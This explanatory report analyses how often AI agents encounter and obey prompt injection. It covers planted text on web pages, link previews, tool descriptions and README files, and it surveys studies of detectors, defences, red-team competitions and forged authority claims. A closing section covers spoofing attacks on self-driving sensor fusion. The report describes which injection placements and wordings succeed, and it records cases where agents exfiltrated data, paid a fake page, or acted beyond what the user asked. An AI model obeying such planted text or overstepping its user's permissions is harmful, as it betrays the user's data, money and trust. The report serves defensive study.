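Unlike the other channels, link previews don't require the user or the agent to decide to read anything. When a link appears in a conversation, many assistants automatically fetch the page's title, description and opening text and add them to the context, so linking to an article may be enough to expose the agent to hostile text. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call an attack through this channel implicit prompt injection and treat it as a subclass of indirect injection, in which the hostile text arrives as a side effect of the software's routine behaviour and the user neither requests nor sees it.

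A small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, was tested in 480 runs with sensitive data in its context. In about 89% of them, the planted text led the agent to send data to an outside server, and in 95% of those successful attacks, checks on the agent's final answer found nothing wrong. These percentages apply only once the hostile preview is already in the context. The user in these tests always asked for a summary of the page, so the runs don't measure how often previews load pages that nobody asked for.

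An agent's exposure therefore can't be estimated from its tool calls alone. The travel assistant might open only three hotel sites, but if a friend's email contains links to 20 more and the software previews them all, n is at least 23. An agent that weighs the value of each page before opening it, as in Dong and colleagues' method, has no control over these previews.

### Planted text on the public web

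Khodayari and colleagues provide the best available estimate of p for the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about the subject. The remaining 9,676 pages amount to about 8 per million. By the formula, an agent reading 100 random pages has a 0.08% chance of reading at least one of these pages. Over 1,000 such tasks, the chance rises to 55%, or less if clustering is strong.

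Little of this text is meant to steal anything. Of the instances in Common Crawl, site operators had placed 81%, and user comments accounted for under 2%. The full collection, which also drew on two databases of internet-connected servers, held 15,387 instances. Common purposes were to make AI systems produce rubbish, to stop them reusing personal or copyrighted material, and to expose bots. Another 1,521 instances were meant to improve the reputation of a product, source or person, which could easily mislead an assistant comparing hotels. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to extract data. Even if all ten pages came from Common Crawl, they would make up fewer than one in 100 million of its pages.

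Much of this text may never reach a model. More than half of the affected pages carried it in their HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends along with a page. An agent whose browsing tool passes on only the visible text would never read it. But a search for known phrases misses anything with unusual wording, and a careful attacker has good reason to avoid the usual phrases. So 8 per million could be too high or too low for a given agent, even before accounting for which pages it chooses to visit.

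Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl, in which an AI model and then people checked the matches. The search mostly found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, and attempts to influence search results or keep agents away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude. Their number rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the starting count. The archive leaves out most social media. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across domains as a sign of organised tooling.

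### Planted text in prompts

Check Point Research reports a much higher figure for traffic to AI systems. Its detections of long malicious prompts rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection, because long prompts are typical of agents processing outside content.

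That is over a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found for web pages, but the two measure different things. One prompt can contain many documents. Some long malicious prompts may have come from users attacking the system themselves, and the figure counts what a detector flagged, which could include false alarms. So the formula shouldn't use 1% as the chance that a web page or an email is hostile. The upward trend is better evidence than the level, but it rests on only three months of data from one company.

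Businesses with no intention of breaking in also plant text. Check Point Research recounts that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of links that offered an AI summary but carried hidden instructions. One click would add a note to the assistant's memory to treat the company as a trusted source. A travel assistant with such a note about a hotel chain might favour that chain for months, and its user would have no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

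### Demonstrations and confirmed harm

Several of the most alarming reports of 2026 describe attacks that researchers carried out in tests. In one controlled test cited by Check Point Research, a single calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet browser expose a user's saved passwords. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that during about ten days in July, four research teams disclosed ways to attack agents. One of them, Manifold Security, found that any other extension in the browser could forge a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. This attack needs no hostile text because the forged click replaces the user's request, so an estimate of exposure based only on what the agent reads would miss it.

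Confirmed harm is easier to find where agents install tools. Check Point Research describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers put 44 malicious skills in a store for OpenClaw. People downloaded them more than 12,500 times, and each download installed software that steals credentials. Because the harm came from ordinary malware, the case is strong evidence that adding tools is risky, but it is only weak evidence of how often agents follow hostile instructions in text.

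There is also evidence that false information reaches chatbots. The Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation, published an estimated 3.6 million articles on about 150 sites in 2024, and Check Point Research cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated its narratives about a third of the time. The chatbots may have picked up these narratives in training as well as from searches. 3.6 million articles are a tiny part of the web, so the network could have had this much influence only by concentrating on topics where its articles made up a large share of the available text.

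There is less evidence of actual losses from instructions planted on web pages. The fake documentation page that Zscaler found told agents to buy a $3 licence, and ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites. In a sandbox test with no real money, Zscaler sent its own agent to the page with a payment tool and no spending limit, and the agent paid when running on four of the 26 models tested. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that none matched the small sum requested on the page. The page also accepted cards, and card payments don't appear in public cryptocurrency records, so it is unknown whether any agent outside the test paid.

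## When an agent obeys hostile text it has read

Zscaler's agent read the same fake page with each of 26 models but paid with only four, so the models differed in compliance, not exposure. A longer context adds risk by increasing exposure, but it can also change compliance. Experiments have found that compliance sometimes rises, possibly because a model with a lot to read loses track of which text it should obey, and sometimes falls, possibly because one hostile sentence among many pages carries little weight.

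### Harmless text around an attack

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks that each involve one long document: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, checking a code change, and summarising an email thread. The documents ran from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas most earlier tests of prompt injection used a few hundred at most. Each document contained planted text meant to bias the result, for example by getting a paper a high score. An attack succeeded if the model's output met the attacker's goal.

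To isolate the effect of length, they kept the paper, the attack and the model the same, and varied only how much of the paper the model saw. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open one. They ran it without protection and with six defences, three of which had worked almost perfectly in other tests with shorter inputs. One of these, SecInfer, failed even when the model read only an abstract, with attacks succeeding 92% of the time. The other two did better. PromptLocate tries to find the planted passage and cut it out before the model reads the document. MetaSecAlign 8B is the same Llama model after extra training to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The attack succeeded at these rates:

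| What the model read | No defence | PromptLocate | MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 92% | 13% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 19% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 45% | 78% |

Extra text made little difference to the undefended model, which nearly always obeyed the hostile text anyway, but it made a large difference to PromptLocate and MetaSecAlign. MetaSecAlign stopped every attack when the model read only an abstract and about one in five when it read the full paper.

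The last row is probably mislabelled, because its figures for the undefended model and all six defences match the averages over all four jobs. The separate results for paper review are 56% for PromptLocate and 100% for MetaSecAlign, so the true effect of length is probably larger than the table suggests. The attack did not cause all of those successes, since MetaSecAlign also gave high scores to 15% of papers with no planted text.

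Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations, which their experiment can't separate. A defence may rely on some signal in the planted text that a larger document dilutes. Or the extra text may change where the planted text sits relative to the user's instruction. Position made no difference for CVs, but it did for code changes. Without a defence, planted text got a code change approved 53% of the time when it was on the first line and 87% when it was on the last.

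The controlled test covers one small model and one kind of document. Six of the eight models in the main tests were about as small, and the other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old. Liu and colleagues warn that the larger 70B version of MetaSecAlign may hold up better. More importantly for agents, the model read one document in a single pass and called no tools, so the results may not carry over to an assistant that collects 20 pages over many steps.

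However, GPT-5.6, a newer model, also did poorly. Averaged over the four jobs, planted text that claimed to come from someone in authority succeeded against it 61% of the time. Without an attack, the model's output happened to meet the attacker's goal in 8% of cases.

### Detectors

Developers can also run a detector, a separate model that checks text for planted instructions before the agent acts on it. It can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm over harmless text. Liu and colleagues tried nine detectors, and most did badly on one count or the other. These are the results for six of them on the generated papers:

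| Detector | Harmless papers flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | 100% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | 43% | 3% |
| Prompt Guard | 4% | 62% |
| PIShield | 0% | 34% |
| A detector built on DeBERTa | 0% | 100% |

PIShield looks like the best compromise here, but it missed 85% of attacks in email threads.

Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one paper in 1,000 is hostile. Prompt Guard would catch 38% of the hostile papers and wrongly flag 4% of the rest, so only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine. A user who had to check every alarm would soon stop checking.

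Splitting a long document into pieces and checking each one makes any planted text a larger share of the text the detector checks at once. In these tests, smaller pieces led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, and no size gave a good balance. The chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of pieces, by the same arithmetic as exposure, so an agent that reads more can expect more false alarms even if none of the text is hostile. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, independently, and rejects a document if it flags any piece. It would reject a harmless document of 40 pieces with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

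### Where the agent finds the text

An agent collects its context from many places, and it doesn't treat them all alike. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, built 30 long tasks in three areas: coding, workflows across applications such as Slack and GitHub, and tool use for things like banking and travel. They planted the same text in different places, changing only the harmful action it requested, and used scripts to check whether the agent had carried out that action. Their main measure is

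P(attack succeeds | agent has read the planted text),

which is compliance with exposure taken out.

An agent running GPT-5.4 complied much more often with text in a project's documentation than with the same text in its code or data. The table shows three of the seven harmful actions in the coding tests.

| Location of the planted text | List every file for later collection | Add code with a known security flaw | Copy a sensitive system file |
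|---|---|---|---|
| README (the project's introduction) | 86% | 79% | 17% |
| TODO (a list of outstanding work) | 61% | 59% | 0% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% | 2% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% |

Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect. A plausible reason is that agents have learned to expect instructions in README and TODO files, where developers normally put them. The researchers measured only behaviour, though, and leave open what happens inside the model. The requested action also mattered. The agent never deleted a system file when the request was in one of these four places.

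Text in a tool's description was more effective than text in any of these files. GPT-5.4 obeyed it at least 97% of the time for five of the seven harmful actions. A new tool can therefore add text that the agent is very likely to obey, even if the agent never uses the tool.

Among the other models, GPT-4o was most easily misled by hostile text in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to text in shared documents and calendars. The travel assistant's riskiest source may therefore change when its developer switches models. Hostile text worked best at the end of a source. In the tool-use tests, GPT-4o obeyed text at the end 51.2% of the time, compared with 39.5% for text at the start.

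When agents didn't comply with the planted text, they usually ignored it and carried on with the task. GPT-4o ignored it in 81.3% of failed attacks, openly rejected it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to obey it in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% of failed attacks and rejected it in 33.2%. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a different set of 496 tasks, scoring whether the agent noticed an attack separately from whether any harm occurred. Agents that avoided harm often hadn't recognised the attack. An agent that overlooks one hostile instruction doesn't warn its user, and it may well follow a more convincing one.

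### Why longer tasks had lower compliance

Guo and colleagues also tested whether compliance depends on when the agent reads the planted text. They ran one workflow task with four sources in all 24 possible reading orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. GPT-5.4 complied 6.8% of the time when the planted text was in the first source it read, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it was in the second, third and fourth, with overlapping margins of error. This gives little support to Rashidi's suggestion that harmless results already in the context make an agent harder to divert, but compliance was so low that the test could easily have missed a modest effect.

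The length of the task had a clearer effect. In the coding tests, compliance averaged 23.8% when the agent had one job, 12.2% when it had two or three, and 10.7% when it had four or five. The difference between the last two groups is within the margin of error. The groups also contained different tasks, so length may not explain all of the drop. Lower compliance on longer tasks is the opposite of what LongPIBench found for its two best defences.

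Both findings can be right, because the two studies added different things to the context. Liu and colleagues surrounded the planted text with more harmless text but kept the model's single task the same. Guo and colleagues gave the agent more tasks, so it had more legitimate instructions to follow as well as more to read. An agent with four other tasks may be less likely to obey a hostile instruction. Extra text alone doesn't seem to have that effect, since the undefended Llama model obeyed at least as often with a full paper as with an abstract.

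Defences can weaken for a different reason, because PromptLocate has to find the planted passage, and MetaSecAlign has to resist it in a document far longer than those on which it had succeeded before. If this account is correct, more context can raise compliance by hiding the attack from the defence or lower it by competing with the attack for the agent's attention, depending on which effect is stronger. This is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require an agent with a built-in defence and separate control over the amount of harmless text and the number of jobs.

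The gap between the two studies is even wider for GPT-5.6. It gave in to 61% of the authority claims in LongPIBench, but it followed Guo and colleagues' planted text only 0.6% of the time in coding tasks and never in the other two areas. Several differences could explain this:

- In LongPIBench, the attacker wanted a biased result from a job the model was already doing. Guo and colleagues' attacker wanted a separate harmful action, such as a bank transfer, which is easier to recognise as wrong.
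- Liu and colleagues wrote the text to suit each job and included false claims about the document's merits, so part of what they measured is input spoofing.
- They also gave GPT models the document under the user's role, which models learn to obey, whereas an agent normally receives outside text as the output of a tool.

The travel assistant could face both kinds of attack. A hotel page that tries to get the hotel recommended resembles the first, and one that tries to make the assistant send money elsewhere resembles the second. An assistant that resists the second kind may not resist the first.

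### Better-written attacks

Guo and colleagues ran their fixed text against eight models. The figures below are average compliance across all the places where they planted it.

| Model | Coding | Workflow | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
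| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

The choice of model mattered more than anything else in the study. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed the hostile text about two-thirds of the time in coding tasks, while GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models almost never did. But using one fixed text is a weak test, because an attacker whose first text fails will try another.

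To see how much the wording mattered, Guo and colleagues trained a small model to write hostile text, using only GPT-4o as its target. They then tested it on GPT-5.4 in 30 tool-use cases not used in training. It succeeded in 33.3% of them, while three standard templates put in the same places succeeded in none. The agent read the planted text every time, so the wording accounted for the whole difference. Thirty cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but GPT-5.4 had looked almost immune in tool use, with an attack success rate of 0.3%. Guo and colleagues didn't report the same test for GPT-5.6 or the Claude models, so the near-zero rates for those models show only that they resist one particular text.

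### Many attempts

People can write more inventive attacks than templates produce. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, and with 13 models that could easily be chance. A model's family was a better predictor of its resistance.

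For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Successes would have become less frequent if participants had been exhausting a small set of weaknesses. Even the most resistant model kept failing at about the same rate after thousands of attempts.

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try many times. If 200 attempts each had an independent 0.5% chance, the probability of at least one success would be

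1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The attempts are probably not independent, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Suppose for simplicity that it can never fail in the other 24, and that participants spread their attempts evenly across all 37. An overall success rate of 0.5% then means a rate of about 1.4% in the 13 weak scenarios. An attacker who makes 200 attempts in one of those succeeds 94% of the time. For a scenario chosen at random from all 37, the chance is 33%, about half the first estimate. Uneven weaknesses always lower this chance when the average rate stays the same.

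The attempts in the competition also depended on one another in other ways that favoured the attacker. Participants saw how the agent responded and could revise their text. For several models, successes began to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found a working method that other attacks could build on. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. Of the five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across many scenarios and models, four each came entirely from a different participant.

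Attacks that work on strong models are especially useful to reuse. Those that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against other models between 44% and 81% of the time. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker can therefore publish only a text that worked in testing, and an agent that reads it faces a risk far above 0.5%.

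On the other hand, unlike most attackers, the participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which harmful action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to a single message. That bound seems right for an attacker who knows little about the agent and gets one try, but too low for one who can practice on a copy of it.

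### Developers' own figures

Newer models do better on the tests their developers publish. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's account of the model's safety tests. In a test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, 2.0% would mean about 0.13% per attempt. Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% could still produce that result. Anthropic describes a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, in its system card as the company's most robust so far on an outside test of indirect injection.

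In OpenAI's tests, its models failed more often against hostile instructions in outside text (indirect attacks) than against those typed into the chat (direct attacks). *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October 2026 card gives GPT-6 Sol a score of 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The model therefore failed on 2.87% of indirect attacks, nearly 300 times the rate for direct ones, though the two sets of attacks may not be equally difficult. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and more often when attacks came through tools and outside content. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

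Independent results for Google's models are mixed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a set of successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Yet in Guo and colleagues' coding and workflow tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed hostile text far more often than any other model. The studies used different texts and tasks, so these results don't show that the newer model got worse.

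Developers' figures are hard to compare for the same reason, and because some count single attempts while others count success after several. They do suggest that leading models now obey hostile text much less often than earlier ones did. If an agent reads ten times as much as its predecessor but is a twentieth as likely to obey each hostile instruction, its overall chance of being misled is about half its predecessor's, as long as attacks haven't improved.

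### Requests that are sometimes legitimate

Most of these tests involve instructions that an agent should always ignore. But agents often have to act on what outsiders write, and training a model to ignore all such text would make it much less useful. Suppose the travel assistant receives an email stating that the user's manager has approved a more expensive hotel. The assistant should book that hotel if the statement is true, but not if it is a trick.

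*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) analyses such cases using contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. On this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. The paper applies the same test to an agent's actions. On this account, an attacker succeeds by misleading the agent about one of these factors, such as who made a request or whether the user agreed to it.

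This leads to an argument that no agent can be both perfectly safe and perfectly useful. Suppose the assistant has no way to check the manager's approval. It sees the same email whether the approval is real or forged, so it must book the hotel with the same probability, a, in both cases. It therefore wrongly refuses a real approval with probability 1 − a and wrongly books on a forged one with probability a. These error rates add up to 1, so the assistant can reduce one only by increasing the other.

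The argument is sound, but it applies only where the agent can't tell the two situations apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that they haven't proved such a case will always exist. To tell them apart, the assistant could ask the manager or look for the approval in a system that outsiders can't edit. Their claim that agents may *always* be vulnerable therefore rests on the expectation that attackers will keep finding claims an agent can't check. That expectation seems reasonable for an agent that deals with strangers all day, and less so for one with a narrow job and good records. The errors also needn't be equally harmful, since asking the user an unnecessary question before booking does far less harm than making a fraudulent payment.

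Their experiments show that current methods handle this kind of judgement badly. They wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one version of each pair, that clause claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. Two detectors tried to tell the versions apart and scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test is hard for a detector that sees only the email, because nothing in the email shows whether the claim is true.

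Training against injection made one model worse at handling some attacks. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority, while SecAlign-70B, a version trained to resist injection, replied to 88.2%. Both models replied almost as often to emails without the claim, so the main problem was that they went beyond the user's request. In another test, neither model obeyed any of 4,300 injections that were more obvious. But when the user had asked for warnings about suspicious content, the original model flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

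Attackers who adapt can exploit this weakness even in stronger models. Emails that falsely claimed authority worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 1% of the time at first. But an attacker using the same model, allowed up to 15 revisions of each email in three separate runs, eventually succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

### Context that lowers compliance

Some kinds of context help an agent recognise requests it should refuse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian created 300 scenarios in which a user let the agent handle certain requests from another person, without listing what was off limits. In some runs, the agent handled one to ten legitimate requests before receiving one that went beyond what the user had allowed. The table shows how often it carried out that last request.

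| Model | No earlier requests | With earlier requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% |

As their context grew, the agents still carried out over 90% of the requests they should have, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act. They seem to have learned from the earlier requests what the user's permission normally covered.

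A clear rule from the user can work even better. In another test, an email thread contained a request the agent could fulfil and a request to write to someone outside the organisation, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, GPT-5.4 never wrote to the outsider, and GPT-5.2 did in 12% of cases. Adding this rule made more difference than most of the changes in length in the other studies.

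Extra context can therefore reduce overall risk even if it increases exposure, as long as compliance falls by a larger factor. Suppose reading the earlier messages doubles the agent's chance of encountering a hostile request, and the rates in the table apply to such requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall risk would fall by about half, because its compliance drops to less than a quarter of what it was. GPT-5.4's risk would rise by about 35%, because its compliance drops by only a third.

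This benefit depends on who wrote the history. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an attacker who shapes an agent's early interactions could make later, more harmful requests seem normal, much as Check Point Research did in its Discord demonstration. The travel assistant can learn what its user normally approves from the user's own past bookings, but a long, friendly email thread with a hotel could have been written to mislead it.

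## What attacks on sensor fusion show about adding inputs

Like an agent, a self-driving car relies on several sources, and an attacker may control one of them. The car's sources are simpler because they are measurements, and engineers can sometimes state exactly how much weight each one gets. Researchers have attacked these systems for years, so there is good evidence on when adding a source makes a system safer or easier to fool.

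### Why cars combine sensors

Most self-driving systems use cameras and LiDAR, which measures the distance to each point its laser pulses hit by timing their reflections. Guesmi and Shafique (2024) explain in *Navigating Threats* that a camera captures colour and fine texture but measures distance poorly, whereas LiDAR measures distance accurately but records no colour or texture. LiDAR also works in the dark. Sensor fusion combines readings from different sensors into one estimate, such as a list of nearby objects and their positions.

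Guesmi and Shafique say the core assumption of fusion is that at least one sensor will usually be reliable. This assumption is reasonable for problems like darkness or a dirty lens, which rarely impair both sensors at once. But an attacker can choose which sensor to falsify and when.

### Weighting by reliability

Suppose two sensors measure the distance to the car ahead. Each makes random errors that average zero and don't depend on the other's. A sensor's variance is its average squared error, so a precise sensor has a low variance. The standard way to combine the readings, inverse-variance weighting, is a weighted average in which each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance:

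w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²), and w₂ = 1 − w₁.

If the variances are 1 and 4, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The variance of the combined estimate is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, the lowest that any weights can give. Adding the poor sensor therefore gives a more precise estimate than the good sensor alone.

An attacker who shifts the better sensor's reading by 10 metres moves the estimate by 8 metres. The same shift in the worse sensor's reading moves it by 2 metres. An attacker can therefore use weights chosen to cope with random noise to decide which sensor to falsify.

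With only the better sensor, the same false reading would have moved the estimate by 10 metres. Adding the second sensor reduces that shift to 8 metres, but the same error in the second sensor would now move the estimate by 2 metres. If an attacker falsifies the first sensor with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, the expected shift is 8p₁ + 2p₂ with both sensors and 10p₁ with one. The second sensor therefore lowers the expected shift only if it is less likely to be attacked than the first (p₂ < p₁). This assumes that harm grows in proportion to the error, which is only roughly true of driving, where a small error may do no harm.

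### When a false source takes over

A moving car has to update its position all the time, usually with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the car should be and then corrects the prediction with each new reading. For a single quantity, the weight it gives to a new reading is

P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the reading. This is inverse-variance weighting with the prediction as the other sensor. If P is 1 and R is 4, the reading gets a weight of 0.2. If a stretch of poor data raises P to 16, the same reading gets a weight of 0.8.

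In GPS spoofing, an attacker broadcasts false satellite signals. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) tested such attacks on the positioning software of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system that combines GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors. Even among the worst attacks they could compute for a recorded drive, 71% moved the estimated position by less than 50 cm. A car has to be more than 90 cm off to leave the road, so fusion usually kept the error too small to do that.

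A few attacks, however, moved the estimate by more than 2 metres. All of them happened when the filter's uncertainty about its estimate was unusually high, so it gave the false GPS readings a lot of weight. Once these had pulled the estimate far enough, the genuine LiDAR readings differed from it so much that the filter's check for bad data began to reject them as outliers.

An attack timed to exploit these moments of uncertainty succeeded far more often than the typical attack. Given two minutes and the best settings for each drive, it took the car off the road at least 97% of the time and onto the wrong side at least 91.3% of the time on each of the six recorded drives. With settings chosen in advance, the averages were 84.2% and 80.7%.

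### False objects and hidden cars

Deciding what is on the road is harder than averaging two distances, and most systems use neural networks to do it. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested eight perception algorithms, which turn sensor readings into a list of objects. Five used a camera and LiDAR, and three used LiDAR alone.

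The first attack tested was naive spoofing, which adds a false object to the LiDAR data without regard to what the camera shows. It succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms, and generally less than 5% of the time against three widely used ones. The exception was EPNet. Nearly 40% of the objects it detected weren't there, even when nobody had altered the data.

A subtler attack also changed only the LiDAR data, but kept it consistent with the camera image. A single camera can't measure distance, so its image can't reveal a false distance reading. This attack defeated all eight algorithms. With the seven tested on recorded road scenes, at least one of many attack settings created a false object for nearly every target car between 15 and 40 metres away, though this isn't the success rate of a single attempt. Making a real car disappear was harder, but with all but one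 algorithm it was possible for about half of the cars at 35 metres.

The camera thus protected these systems only on matters that its own images could verify. It gave them a lot of protection against naive spoofing and almost none against false distances.

A fusion model may not use relevant evidence in the camera images. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, hid cars from a fusion model by changing only the LiDAR data. In simulations with 100 cars, the attack's success rate rose from 39% to 99% as the amount of false data grew tenfold. Distant cars were easier to hide, probably because they produce fewer genuine LiDAR points. The simulated attacker knew the model's internal parameters, which would often be hard to obtain.

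### The less important sensor

In the averaging example, the best target is the sensor with the most weight. But effort also matters to an attacker, and the attack surface measure accounts for this by dividing potential damage by the effort of gaining access. Falsifying LiDAR takes specialised equipment, whereas putting a printed pattern in front of a camera is cheap.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, attacked fusion models through the camera, even though those models get most of their three-dimensional information from LiDAR. They compromised all six models they tested. The models' average confidence score for a target object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. For two of the models, a pattern placed in the background could also hide nearby objects, and it reduced overall detection accuracy from 0.824 to 0.353, where 1 is perfect.

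The camera was also a weak point in systems that pair it with radar. Zhou (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five such algorithms and found that moderate changes to the camera input badly degraded both object detection and distance estimates. Zhou concludes that fusion alone doesn't guarantee robustness. An attacker's best target is the sensor that offers the most influence for the least effort, and the fusion weights measure only the influence.

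### What to do when sensors disagree

Whether a second sensor helps also depends on how the system handles disagreement. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of falsifying each sensor, independently, and can use a falsified sensor either to invent an object or to hide one. These are the chances of success under three simple rules:

| Rule for reporting an object | Attacker invents an object | Attacker hides an object |
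|---|---|---|
| The car has only one sensor | 20% | 20% |
| Both sensors must detect it | 4% | 36% |
| Either sensor is enough | 36% | 4% |

Requiring both sensors to agree cuts the risk of accepting a false object to a fifth, but nearly doubles the risk of missing a real one. Accepting a detection from either sensor does the reverse. Adding a sensor can therefore make a car safer against one attack and more vulnerable to another. Neural networks learn their own ways of combining sensors and don't strictly follow any of these rules. But something like the agreement rule may explain why naive false objects rarely fooled Hallyburton and colleagues' fusion algorithms, while Yang, Ji and colleagues could hide cars through LiDAR alone.

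An attacker who can falsify both sensors at once can defeat any of the rules. *SoK* (2026), a review that classifies 20 kinds of attack on car perception, warns that using several sensors creates new attack surfaces, and it simulates a combined attack on the camera and LiDAR. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tested a similar attack on a larger scale by adding matching false objects to the camera and LiDAR data of 400 recorded road scenes. The perception model detected the false object in 342 scenes (85.5%). The attack succeeded 88% of the time with false cars and 83% with false pedestrians.

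Khan and Hasan's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that false agreement between sensors defeats fusion, because they report no comparison in which they falsified only one sensor. Their system's final detector is PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues classify as using LiDAR alone. If the detector made little use of the camera image, the false LiDAR data alone could have produced most of the 342 successes. The simulation also assumes that both physical attacks have succeeded and are perfectly aligned, which would be difficult to achieve on a real road.

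### Preparing for one corrupted source

Developers usually train a fusion model to be accurate on ordinary data, which doesn't determine how it will behave when one source is wrong. If two sensors always agree in training, a model that relies on the first is as accurate as one that relies on both equally, and the difference shows only when the first sensor has a fault.

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, proposed training on the worst case instead. For each source in turn, they corrupt that source, leave the others alone and measure the model's error. The largest of these errors is the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

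loss = maxᵢ L(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ)).

Here f is the model, y is the right answer, xᵢ is the reading from source i, εᵢ is the corruption added to it, and L measures the error.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two distance sensors, a false shift of 10 metres in one of them moves the estimate by up to 8 metres. Equal weights reduce that maximum to 5 metres, the lowest any fixed weights can achieve, but they raise the variance from 0.8 to 1.25. That is higher than the variance of the better sensor alone, so against random noise the car would do better to discard its second sensor. Estimators such as the median, which can ignore an outlying reading, avoid some of this loss of accuracy as long as fewer than half of the sources are false.

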